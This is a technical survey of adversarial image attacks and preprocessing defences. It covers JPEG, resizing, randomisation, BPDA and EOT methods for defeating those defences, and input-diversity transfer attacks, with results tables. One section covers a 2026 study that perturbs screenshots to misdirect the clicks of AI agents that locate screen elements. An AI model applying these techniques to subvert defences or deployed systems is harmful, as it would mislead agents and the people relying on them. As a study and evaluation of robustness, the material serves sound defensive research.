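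An attacker can also make adversarial images more likely to survive preprocessing without knowing which preprocessor is used. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed perturbations that withstand random Gaussian noise, using a budget of 15. These perturbations also had lower destruction rates than ordinary ones under other image transformations, which the attack had not accounted for. The destruction rate therefore depends on both the attack and the transformation, and a preprocessor that stops a plain iterative attack may be less effective against a better attack, even when neither attacker knows the preprocessor.

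### When compression causes the mistakes

If rounding removes perturbations, coarser rounding should remove more of them. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues tested this in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) by varying the JPEG quality. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, which they rescaled to 48×48 pixels. They used the one-step attack and DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

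Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 network classified 82.88% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 28.97% under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.02 and to 27.44% under DeepFool. As Das and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality, the attacks' success rate first fell and then rose.

The way they counted successes helps to explain the reversal. They counted the images that the network classified correctly before the attack but misclassified after both attack and compression. An image that the network misclassified only because of the compression therefore counted as a success for the attacker. A CIFAR-10 image contains 16 of JPEG's 8×8 blocks, so coarse rounding damages the object itself. Das and colleagues saw no comparable drop in accuracy at low quality on the larger traffic-sign images.

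Das and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 network on compressed images. The network trained at quality 20 did best on test images of quality 20 and worst on those of quality 100, which supports the view that compression artefacts reduced the original network's accuracy. They then had nine retrained networks vote on copies of each image at nine quality settings. The vote raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 79.57% under the one-step attack and 82.71% under DeepFool. These figures don't measure the effect of JPEG alone, because the voting networks had different weights from the network the attacker used.

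DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 fell most steeply at quality 100, where JPEG hardly rounds the coefficients. Das and colleagues propose that DeepFool mainly alters the colour channels, whose resolution JPEG halves at every quality setting. A simpler possibility is that DeepFool barely moves images across the decision boundary, so almost any small change can move them back.

Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, show more clearly how the best amount of compression depends on the attack. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images and compressed each result to a fixed peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of how closely the compressed image matches the adversarial image that went in:

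PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

A lower PSNR means heavier compression. At 31 decibels the typical pixel error is about 7 levels, and at 23 decibels it is about 18. The table gives accuracy in per cent after JPEG compression.

| Compression | One step, budget 5 | One step, budget 10 | One step, budget 20 | Iterative, budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 1.6 |
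| 31 dB | 36.9 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 3.1 |
| 28 dB | 50.2 | 31.9 | 28.3 | 22.9 |
| 25 dB | 49.9 | 45.7 | 31.7 | 45.2 |
| 23 dB | 37.9 | 41.5 | 36.1 | 39.3 |

For one-step perturbations, the best setting moves from 28 to 25 to 23 decibels as the budget grows, so an operator who doesn't know the size of the attack can't pick the best setting in advance. At 23 decibels, accuracy is between 36% and 42% in every column, which suggests that damage from compression is now what mainly limits accuracy. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unattacked images compressed the same way, which would have tested this.

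The iterative attack was the most damaging without compression, but its extra steps gave it little advantage under heavy compression. At 25 decibels, the network was as accurate on iterative-attack images as on one-step images with a budget of 10. With light compression, at 31 decibels, its accuracy on the iterative-attack images was still only 3.1%.

JPEG2000, the other format in the comparison, uses wavelets (short localised waves) and does not cut the image into 8×8 blocks. Aydemir and colleagues expected it to do better than JPEG because it distorts images less at high compression. It did better at the highest compression their software allowed, with 63.4% accuracy against JPEG's 47.5% for the smallest one-step perturbations, and 51.1% against 22.9% for the iterative ones.

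Neither JPEG nor JPEG2000 is clearly better at equal PSNR. In the sixteen comparisons by Aydemir and colleagues, accuracy is higher with JPEG2000 in nine, higher with JPEG in six, and tied in one, although they write in their discussion that JPEG does better. Their maximum-compression test did not compare the formats at equal file size, since the JPEG2000 files were about 5 KB and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5 KB.

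### The same filter in front of a different network

An attacker who does not know the transformation may still know the target network, and the results differ depending on whether they do. Shaham and colleagues tested both cases with adversarial versions of 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, all computed on Inception-v3. In what they call the grey-box setting, they filtered the images and classified them with Inception-v3. In the black-box setting, they classified the filtered images with Inception-v4, so the attacker knew neither the network nor the filter.

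Their filters included JPEG, a low-pass filter that suppresses fine detail, and soft-thresholding, which shrinks an image's wavelet coefficients and sets the smallest to zero. For JPEG they used quality 23, which in common JPEG software makes the rounding steps more than twice as large as at quality 50. They chose each filter's settings to work best in the grey-box tests, so the grey-box results show the filters at their best.

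In the grey-box setting, JPEG mostly did as well as or better than the other filters against one-step, iterative and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but soft-thresholding did better against large one-step perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner attack is an iterative method that searches for a small perturbation by penalising its length.

In the black-box setting, perturbations with a Euclidean norm below about 8% of the image's seldom fooled Inception-v4 even without a filter, so the filters had little to undo and none helped. Above that size, JPEG was the best filter against one-step and iterative attacks, but it did poorly against Carlini–Wagner, where soft-thresholding was effective. A filter that looks strong when the attacker has the exact network may therefore add little when the attack has to transfer from a different network.

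Shaham and colleagues used the scoring method of Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 applied JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and image quilting to input images. Total variation minimisation smooths an image in a way meant to keep its main edges, and quilting rebuilds it from small patches of other images. Results for these defences also need to be sorted by whether the attacker had the network, the defence, both or neither, because only an attacker without the defence does not know the transformation.

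### Moving or resizing an image by one pixel

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding as a defence. They later used the same operations inside an attack, as input diversity. The defence resizes a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a 331×331 background of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image.

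"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" reports tests of random resizing and padding on 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of its networks classified correctly. Two smaller tests used 500 of these images, first resized to 330×330 pixels. One added a single row and column of zeros, which leaves only four positions for the image. The attacker optimised the perturbation for three of them and the target used the fourth, so the attacker had partial knowledge of the transformation. The other test enlarged the finished adversarial image from 330 to 331 pixels.

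The figures below show percentage accuracy on Inception-v3. In each pair, the first is for the version of the network the attacker used, and the second is for the version with the new transformation.

| Attack | Random resizing and padding | New padding position | Enlarging by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, budget 2 | 33.2 → 65.1 | 36.4 → 39.6 | 30.8 → 56.2 |
| One step, budget 10 | 33.0 → 52.4 | 34.5 → 38.8 | 36.4 → 51.0 |
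| DeepFool | 0.0 → 98.3 | 0.9 → 97.2 | 2.6 → 99.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 → 96.9 | 0.8 → 70.2 | 2.6 → 97.8 |

DeepFool fooled the network on almost every image in the three positions it had used, but on fewer than 3% in the fourth, although the network's weights were the same and the image had moved by only a pixel. One-step perturbations lost only 3 to 4 percentage points of success. The shift probably matters because some layers of these networks move their filters several pixels at a time, so a small shift changes how the filters line up with the perturbation.

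Enlarging the image by one pixel weakened one-step attacks more than shifting it with padding did. If the software interpolates bilinearly, pixels near one edge are almost copies of the old ones, while those in the middle are equal averages of neighbouring old pixels. Averaging weakens any part of the perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, whereas a shift leaves the pattern intact. But the tests also differ in what the attacker knew, since only the padding test let the attacker prepare for several versions.

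Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks to iterative methods overfitting the network. Their comparison can't establish this, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for small perturbations, while the one-step attack changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed. A perturbation only just large enough to change the label would be fragile however many steps it took to compute.

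They also found that random changes to brightness, saturation, hue and contrast were each much less effective than resizing and padding. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found low destruction rates for brightness and contrast.

The defence, combined with a network trained on adversarial images, came second among 107 entries in a public competition in 2017, with a score of 0.924 over 156 attacks. The same kind of network without the randomisation scored 0.773 and came 56th. The second-placed entry also averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image and mirrored some of them, so resizing and padding were not the only additions.

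### Resizing with the same budget for every attack

A resizing test from the following year removes one of these confusions by giving every attack the same budget of 16. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, a report on their entry to an attack competition, computed perturbations on Inception-v3. They enlarged the adversarial images from 299 to 399 pixels, shrank them to 199 and enlarged them back to 299. They then counted how often the network's label differed from its label for the original image. The percentages before and after resizing were:

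| Attack | Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 71 → 46 | 28 → 21 | 34 → 30 |
| Iterative | 99 → 36 | 12 → 9 | 18 → 13 |
| Momentum | 99 → 63 | 38 → 25 | 45 → 34 |
| Trained generator | 97 → 54 | 93 → 34 | 95 → 72 |

On the surrogate, the plain iterative attack went from 28 percentage points ahead of the one-step attack to 10 behind it. A smaller budget therefore doesn't fully explain why iterative attacks are more fragile, although an iterative attack can still leave some pixels short of the limit. The momentum attack lost about the same proportion of its successes as the one-step attack, which fits the view that momentum reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

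Plain iteration's success rate fell by 63 percentage points on the surrogate but by only 3 and 5 points on the other two networks, where it was already low. The proportional loss was also smaller on those networks, at about a quarter of the successes compared with nearly two thirds on the surrogate. Perturbations that transferred to a different network were apparently also more likely to survive resizing.

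The last row of the table shows that a perturbation that transfers well between networks does not always survive resizing. These perturbations were produced by a neural network trained in advance to fool Inception-v3. Before resizing, they transferred far better than the others. After resizing, their success rate fell from 93% to 34% on Inception-ResNet-v2, but only to 72% on ResNet-101, so the loss also depends on which network receives the resized image.

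Shrinking an image to 199 pixels and enlarging it again also blurs it, which can change the predicted label even without an attack. The test did not measure this effect on unattacked images, so some of the "after" figures may be too high.

### Models that locate screen elements

Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2018 and uses image classifiers. *MissClick*, from August 2026, found the same weakness in two much larger models that choose where to click on a screen, OS-Atlas and UGround. Its attacks used full access to each model's weights, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 100 iterative steps. An untargeted attack succeeded if the click landed outside the correct element, and a targeted one if it landed inside an element the attacker had chosen.

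The researchers counted only tasks that the model had completed correctly on the original screenshot, 1,071 for OS-Atlas and 1,123 for UGround. They then applied either JPEG at quality 75 or a light Gaussian blur to the finished adversarial screenshots. Success rates, in per cent, were:

| Preprocessor | OS-Atlas, untargeted | OS-Atlas, targeted | UGround, untargeted | UGround, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
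| None | 75.07 | 44.86 | 72.93 | 62.67 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 19.61 | 4.55 | 16.83 | 3.75 |
| Blur | 20.92 | 3.12 | 13.09 | 2.25 |

In *MissClick*, JPEG compression removed about three quarters of the untargeted successes and at least nine tenths of the targeted ones. This gap is partly due to the definitions, because a click that misses the attacker's chosen element may still be wrong and so count as an untargeted success. Kurakin and colleagues also found that a targeted attack, the least-likely-label method, was the easiest to destroy.

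*MissClick* used a 100-step attack, and the drop it reports is closer to the high destruction rates that Kurakin and colleagues found for iterative attacks. Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG at the same quality did little against perturbations of 10 levels, but their attack took a single step, which may explain the difference.

For comparison, the researchers tested untargeted images made on one model against the other, without a preprocessor. Those made on OS-Atlas succeeded on UGround 17.01% of the time, and those made on UGround succeeded on OS-Atlas 38.56% of the time. JPEG therefore disrupted the attack much more than changing the model did for images made on UGround, but slightly less for images made on OS-Atlas.

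Some of the attack's remaining successes may be failures caused by JPEG compression rather than the perturbation. Over all 1,272 tasks in the collection, JPEG lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on unattacked screenshots by 4.95 percentage points, or 63 tasks, so at least 63 tasks it had originally completed must fail after compression alone. With the attack and JPEG together, 210 tasks failed, and 30% or more of those failures might have happened without a perturbation. For UGround, the net loss from JPEG was only 10 tasks, compared with 189 failures under attack.

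### Clean accuracy and what an unaware attacker can show

The accuracy lost to preprocessing on unattacked images varied widely. Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network. In Shaham and colleagues' tests, JPEG at quality 23 lowered it by 5.5 points on Inception-v4 and 7.3 on Inception-v3, while soft-thresholding lowered it by 2.6 and 4.5. In *MissClick*, OS-Atlas lost 4.95 points with JPEG at quality 75, but UGround lost only 0.79. Xie and colleagues started from images that every network classified correctly, so their preprocessor could only lower accuracy, whereas in the *MissClick* figures any tasks that compression happened to correct offset some of the losses.

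Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share p of incoming images carries a perturbation, and the preprocessor saves g correct answers per attacked image but loses c per unattacked one. It reduces the total number of mistakes only if

p > c / (c + g)

For OS-Atlas, JPEG prevented about 594 untargeted misclicks when every screenshot carried an attack, and caused 63 when none did. It therefore prevents more misclicks than it causes only if more than roughly 10% of screenshots (63/657) carry an attack. For UGround, this threshold is below 2%. An operator might still use JPEG when attacks are rarer than the threshold if the misclicks an attacker wants do more harm than accidental ones.

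This calculation assumes that attackers continue to ignore the preprocessor. An attack that survives anyway, such as the one-step perturbations that Kurakin and colleagues photographed, demonstrates a real weakness, because an attacker who knew about the camera could use the same perturbation. A failed attack shows only that the particular perturbation was fragile. *MissClick* therefore says that its results do not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessor. Such attacks later broke several of the defences described here.

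## Experiments in which the attacker knows the transformation

An attacker who knows that the target crops, pads or resizes its input only has to copy the target's settings, including the interpolation method and any anti-aliasing. JPEG compression takes more work because its rounding step has zero gradient. The attacker has to substitute another gradient, and some substitutes work much better than others.

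### A substitute for rounding

Shin and Song (2017) replaced rounding with a third-order polynomial, as *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes. Let z be a coefficient divided by its quantisation step, and let ⌊z⌉ be z rounded to the nearest whole number. The substitute is

r(z) = ⌊z⌉ + (z − ⌊z⌉)³

The approximation ⌊z⌉ + (z − ⌊z⌉)³, where ⌊z⌉ is z rounded to the nearest whole number, matches true rounding when z is a whole number and differs from it by at most 0.125, halfway between two whole numbers. Its slope is 3(z − ⌊z⌉)², which is 0.0075 at z = 0.05 and about 0.61 at z = 0.45. The gradient therefore gives more weight to coefficients that would round to a different whole number after a small change. A substitute with a slope of 1 everywhere would give coefficients at 0.05 and 0.45 equal weight.

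The rest of the JPEG pipeline is easy to differentiate, so the attacker can place this approximate JPEG in front of the surrogate and attack the two as a single network. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* credits Shin and Song with showing that adversarial images can survive JPEG compression.

Reich (2023), in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*, compared several differentiable versions of JPEG. He attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images, computing each perturbation through one of these versions and then compressing the perturbed image with real JPEG at the same quality. The table gives the network's accuracy, in per cent, after a ten-step iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 3 levels, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Each figure is an average over the quality settings in its range.

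| Approximation used in the attack | Qualities 1–99 | Qualities 1–10 | Qualities 11–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.8 | 33.4 | 71.0 |
| Fourier series for rounding | 43.4 | 24.4 | 45.8 |
| Earlier straight-through method | 25.3 | 14.7 | 26.6 |
| Shin and Song's polynomial | 15.1 | 9.0 | 15.9 |
| Reich's version | 14.4 | 8.0 | 15.2 |

The straight-through method rounds on the forward pass and passes the gradient back as if rounding had not happened. Reich's version keeps the polynomial but adds details that Shin and Song left out, such as limiting decoded pixels to the range 0 to 255 and keeping the quantisation table's entries within their permitted range. These details matter most under extreme compression. For one image at quality 1, Shin and Song's output had a PSNR of 18 decibels relative to real JPEG, compared with 36 for Reich's. At ordinary qualities, Shin and Song's 2017 method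 gave almost as strong an attack as Reich's.

A closer imitation of JPEG does not guarantee a stronger attack. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method matches real JPEG more closely than the best earlier one, by 3.47 decibels on average and 9.51 decibels under strong compression. In its measurements, the earlier straight-through method also matched real JPEG more closely than Shin and Song's method, at 40.0 decibels against 38.7, but its attacks were weaker, leaving accuracy 10 percentage points higher.

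The slope of the rounding substitute probably explains this. When Reich changed only the substitute within his own version, accuracy after the attack was 14.4% with the polynomial and 25.7% with a constant slope of 0.1. The second figure is close to the straight-through result, as expected, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which hardly changes when every slope is multiplied by the same number. With a Fourier series, whose slope keeps changing sign, accuracy was 39.5%.

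Reich did not include an attack computed without JPEG, so his figures rank the approximations but don't show how much an attacker gains by knowing about the compression.

### When the target uses another quality setting

Every quality setting has its own rounding boundaries, and a perturbation that exploits one set of boundaries may miss another. Take an image coefficient of 45 in the finest pattern, to which the attacker adds 8. The standard table, scaled in the usual way, gives these results:

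| Quality | Step | Decoded without the perturbation | Decoded with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

An attacker who planned for JPEG quality 50 can produce a large change in a single coefficient at that quality and none at quality 75, even though quality 75 preserves more of the image. Lighter compression than the attacker expected therefore does not always help the attacker. A whole perturbation spans thousands of coefficients, so its overall effect should vary less abruptly than the change in one coefficient.

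Shin and Song combined gradients from several JPEG quality settings, which amounts to expectation over transformation (EOT) with a short, fixed list of transformations. Each step requires computing one gradient per setting.

It makes sense to include an uncompressed copy in the list. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that attacks made through an approximation of JPEG stopped working when the target did not use JPEG. This can happen because the attacker maximises the loss only on the compressed image, so the uncompressed one need not fool the model.

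An attacker can also estimate the target's setting. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) chooses the quality value for its JPEG layer from data, because this value largely determines how closely the layer matches a platform's processing.

### Running the real transformation forwards

Some preprocessors are harder to imitate than JPEG, or have no convenient formula. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets the attacker work without an accurate imitation. It runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass and uses a smooth approximation, often the identity function, only to compute the gradient on the backward pass.

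Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA and found that the attack often needed the real preprocessor in the forward pass. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. An attack optimised against the stand-in may produce a perturbation that the real preprocessor removes. Each BPDA step is still slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than it would with exact gradients.

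*MetaCloak-JPEG* includes a JPEG layer of this kind in its method for protecting photographs. Athalye and colleagues had already attacked a JPEG defence in 2018 by treating compression as the identity on the backward pass, although *MetaCloak-JPEG* describes straight-through estimation through the whole JPEG pipeline as new for adversarial images. The paper also argues that the layer gives the optimiser information about which frequencies survive. With a slope of 1, that information can come only from the compressed image on the forward pass. Reich's results suggest the polynomial would be the stronger choice.

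### Published defences under an aware attack

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Their attacker had the network's weights and knew the defence, including the distribution of any random settings, but could not predict a particular random draw. Seven of the nine defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which give a standard attack no useful gradient to follow. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially.

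Three of the seven defenses process an ordinary image before classification. The table compares the accuracy their designers reported under attack with the accuracy under the new attacks.

| Defence | Images | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
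| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to the transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed. EOT was enough against cropping and rescaling. Against JPEG and reducing the number of colour levels, they used BPDA with the identity function. They combined EOT with BPDA against total variation minimisation and image quilting because both are random and non-differentiable. Accuracy fell to zero at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues note in a footnote that the defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how the quilting works.

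In their strongest test of random resizing and padding, Xie and colleagues optimised each perturbation over a small, fixed set of patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at every step, so that the perturbation could not overfit to a fixed set. They kept every pixel change within 0.031, or about 8/255, and counted an image as a success only if the network misclassified it in ten out of ten random draws. Even so, the network gave every image the attacker's chosen label.

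PixelDefend searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, then replaces the input with that image. Its designers thought that differentiating through this search would take too much computation, but an attacker using BPDA does not need to do so.

The ImageNet attacks targeted randomly chosen labels. Targeted attacks had been the easiest to disrupt when the attacker ignored the preprocessor, as in *MissClick*. The contrast suggests that the earlier attacks failed largely because they were not matched to the preprocessor, although the models and tasks were very different.

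### Why a standard attack is often enough

For several years, researchers took these results to mean that attacking a random defence requires EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* using standard projected gradient descent, a form of the plain iterative attack. The attack ran every image through the defence but drew only one random transformation per step, instead of averaging over several.

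In one case study, the defence rotated each image by a random angle between −90° and 90°. The attacker targeted a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 50 gradient computations per image. The attacker used these computations for either 10 steps with five rotations each or 50 steps with one each. Both versions fooled the network on 100% of images in the untargeted test and 99.0% in the targeted one.

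The attack draws a new rotation at each step and adds the steps together, so it averages over the rotations anyway. Suppose a random draw gives the right sign for a pixel's gradient 60% of the time, and each step moves the pixel by one level. After 50 steps, the pixel has made about 30 moves in the right direction and 20 in the wrong one, for a net movement of 10 levels, which is enough to use up a budget of 8. If the sign were right only 51% of the time, the expected net movement would be one level, which is much smaller than the noise.

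Gao and colleagues then reran five evaluations from earlier papers without EOT. Athalye and colleagues had attacked random resizing and padding using 1,000 steps with 30 samples each, or 30,000 gradients. The standard attack needed 200 gradients and also succeeded on every image. One defence by Guo and colleagues classifies 30 random crops and takes a majority vote. The attack used a single crop per step and succeeded on 99.0% of images against this defence after Gao and colleagues cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.001. It succeeded on between 96.1% and 100% of images against the other three defences.

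Their conclusion that most random defences lack sufficient randomness rests on less evidence than the five results suggest. Only two of the five defences, resizing and cropping, transform the input at random. Of the others, one drops units inside the network, one is a statistical detector, and one is not random, though earlier researchers had used averaging to attack it. The rotation test and a further experiment with random image noise also support the conclusion.

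Averaging gradients over several random samples at each step did help against heavier randomness. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. Gao and colleagues attacked such a defence on ImageNet with noise of standard deviation 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 gradients per image, an attack that took 100 steps and averaged ten samples at each step reached a targeted success rate of 40.3%, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one sample each.

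### Training a network to ignore the transformation

Strong random transformations also make a network worse at classifying ordinary images. Developers usually repair this by training the network further on transformed images, until it gives the same answer with or without the transformation. Gao and colleagues argue that this repair removes the protection. In the ideal case the network F satisfies

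F(t(x)) = F(x)

for every image x and every transformation t that the defence might draw. The defended network is then the same function as the undefended one, so any perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

They illustrate the steps in between with a classifier whose input is a single number instead of an image. Inputs from the two classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 and +1, and the undefended classifier reports the sign of the input. The attacker can move the input by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for the average shift, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining randomness.

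*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* measures robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. The last column below is that share multiplied by the accuracy without an attack.

| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Share of all inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
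| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The random shift does not change the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack, although measured robustness rises from 59.4% to 70.4%. The measure rises because the defence makes the classifier wrong on some inputs even without an attack, and the usual way of counting leaves those inputs out. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of such defences to the errors the defences introduce. The exact 50% depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

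Gao and colleagues ran a test on images using BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a random order. The full version draws on 25 transformations, and attackers took three years to break it. Gao and colleagues used up to six, including blurs, noise and a swirl, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After further training, the network's accuracy on unattacked images rose above 90%, and the same attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

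The results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 are less clear. Gao and colleagues attacked the network before and after training it on noisy images, using a targeted attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step. The figures are percentages.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
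| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Training made the attack more successful at every noise level, as the argument predicts. But random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so three of the four untrained networks were barely working, and the attack's failures against them are weak evidence of robustness. The trained networks are more informative, and at the heavier noise levels they still resisted most of the targeted attacks. The table doesn't include the same networks run without noise, so it doesn't show how much of this resistance comes from the random noise at test time and how much from the training. Gao and colleagues make an exception for randomised smoothing as a way of certifying that a particular decision is robust.

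The equation must hold for every input, including adversarial ones, but training on transformed versions of ordinary images does not normally ensure this. A network can be nearly invariant on ordinary images and far from invariant on adversarial ones. For instance, Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding reduced accuracy on unattacked images only slightly but undid almost every DeepFool attack computed without it. An attacker who included the randomness could still defeat the defence, but the difference in invariance means that high accuracy on transformed images cannot by itself prove a defence useless. Gao and colleagues recommend looking for defences whose randomness affects only adversarial inputs.

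DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in it, since removing the noise restores the invariance that adding it takes away. They also suspected that the attack its designers used to test it, with 100 steps and 20 to 30 samples per step, was too weak. Attacking just eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware, so they could not check, and their claim about DiffPure was a prediction.

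### Knowing the preprocessor without having the target

Nearly all of these attackers also had the target's weights. An attacker with the weights can produce any image that a transfer attacker can, so with the same preprocessor and perturbation budget, transfer can't succeed more often than the best possible attack with full access. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 0%, which puts this upper limit at 100% and doesn't show how often a perturbation made on another network would succeed.

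The limit applies to the best possible attack, and a badly designed one can do worse than a transfer attack. Thermometer encoding, another defence that Athalye and colleagues studied, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros marking which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their full-access attack. Adversarial images transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues treat a transfer attack outperforming a full-access attack as a sign that the full-access attack has no useful gradient. Their own attack, which used BPDA, lowered accuracy to 30%.

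Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone with limited knowledge of it. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their paper, they say it helps in the black-box setting, where the attacker cannot see inside the model, but they found no evidence that it works against an attacker with full access. They explain that the random draws add noise to the target's answers, so an attacker with few queries struggles to find an image that stays on the wrong side of a shifting decision boundary. They add that an attacker may still be able to work out the preprocessor from the target's responses and average over its random transformations locally, unless the range of transformations changes over time.

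A transfer attacker does not query the target while searching for a perturbation, so randomness in the target's outputs cannot disrupt the search. Random preprocessing can therefore protect the target only if the finished perturbation fails under the transformation the target draws. The attacker can prepare for this by averaging over likely transformations when computing the perturbation on the surrogate.

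## Benchmarks and experiments on random transformations inside the attack

Input diversity (DI) was an early attempt to improve transfer by randomly transforming the image inside the attack, and researchers have since proposed many similar methods. Benchmarks suggest that some of the reported progress came from the newer methods using more transformed copies of the image.

### The DI algorithm

Xie and colleagues tested DI on images of 299×299 pixels, with a budget of 15 levels and a step size α of 1. Each step of their attack runs as follows:

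1. With probability p, the attacker transforms a copy of the current image xₙ. Otherwise the copy stays as it is.
2. To transform the copy, the attacker draws a whole number r between 299 and 329, resizes the copy to r×r pixels and places it at a random position on a 330×330 background of zeros.
3. The surrogate classifies the copy, and the attacker computes the loss for the correct label.
4. The attacker carries the gradient back to xₙ. The zeros in the border do not depend on xₙ, so their gradient entries drop out. The rest pass back through the interpolation.
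5. The attacker updates xₙ and clips the result, as in the plain iterative attack.

The update is therefore

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(∇J(T(xₙ; p), y)) }

where T(xₙ; p) is the transformed copy with probability p and xₙ otherwise. Xie and colleagues' settings give about 19 steps, each with new random draws. If r is 315, for instance, the picture grows by about 5% and leaves 15 columns of zeros, perhaps 6 on the left and 9 on the right.

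DI needs one gradient per step, the same as the plain iterative attack, which is DI with p = 0. It also combines easily with momentum, since the attacker can add each new gradient to the running total as usual.

### The original results

Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5 and tested the attack on seven networks. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for perturbations computed on ResNet-152. The last column gives the results for a version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial images from several networks.

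| Attack | ResNet-152 (the surrogate itself) | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 75.2 | 34.4 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 12.4 |
| Iterative | 99.1 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 14.9 | 5.4 |
| Iterative with DI | 99.2 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 44.8 | 13.0 |
| Momentum | 99.0 | 50.1 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 18.2 |
| Momentum with DI | 99.2 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 35.2 |

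DI more than doubled the iterative attack's success rate on every other network without lowering it on the surrogate. It also raised the momentum attack's success rate by 29 to 33 percentage points on the three standard targets, so DI and momentum seem to correct partly different faults.

ResNet-152 was the best surrogate. When Inception-v3 was the surrogate, input diversity (DI) raised the plain iterative attack's success rate by 12.5 to 20.7 percentage points on the other standard networks. Against the adversarially trained Inception-v3, DI raised it only from 3.3% to 5.5%, which was still below the one-step attack's 8.0%.

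DI also improves the transfer of attacks that don't use the sign of the gradient. When Carlini–Wagner images were crafted on ResNet-152, DI raised their success rate on Inception-v3 from 11.4% to 33.0%. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but attacks that used resizing with padding transferred best.

To study p, they attacked six networks at once by averaging the networks' logits, the scores a network computes before turning them into probabilities, and then tested the perturbations on a seventh network. As p rose from 0 to 1, success fell on the six surrogates and rose on the seventh network. Even small values of p greatly increased success on the seventh network while reducing it only slightly on the others.

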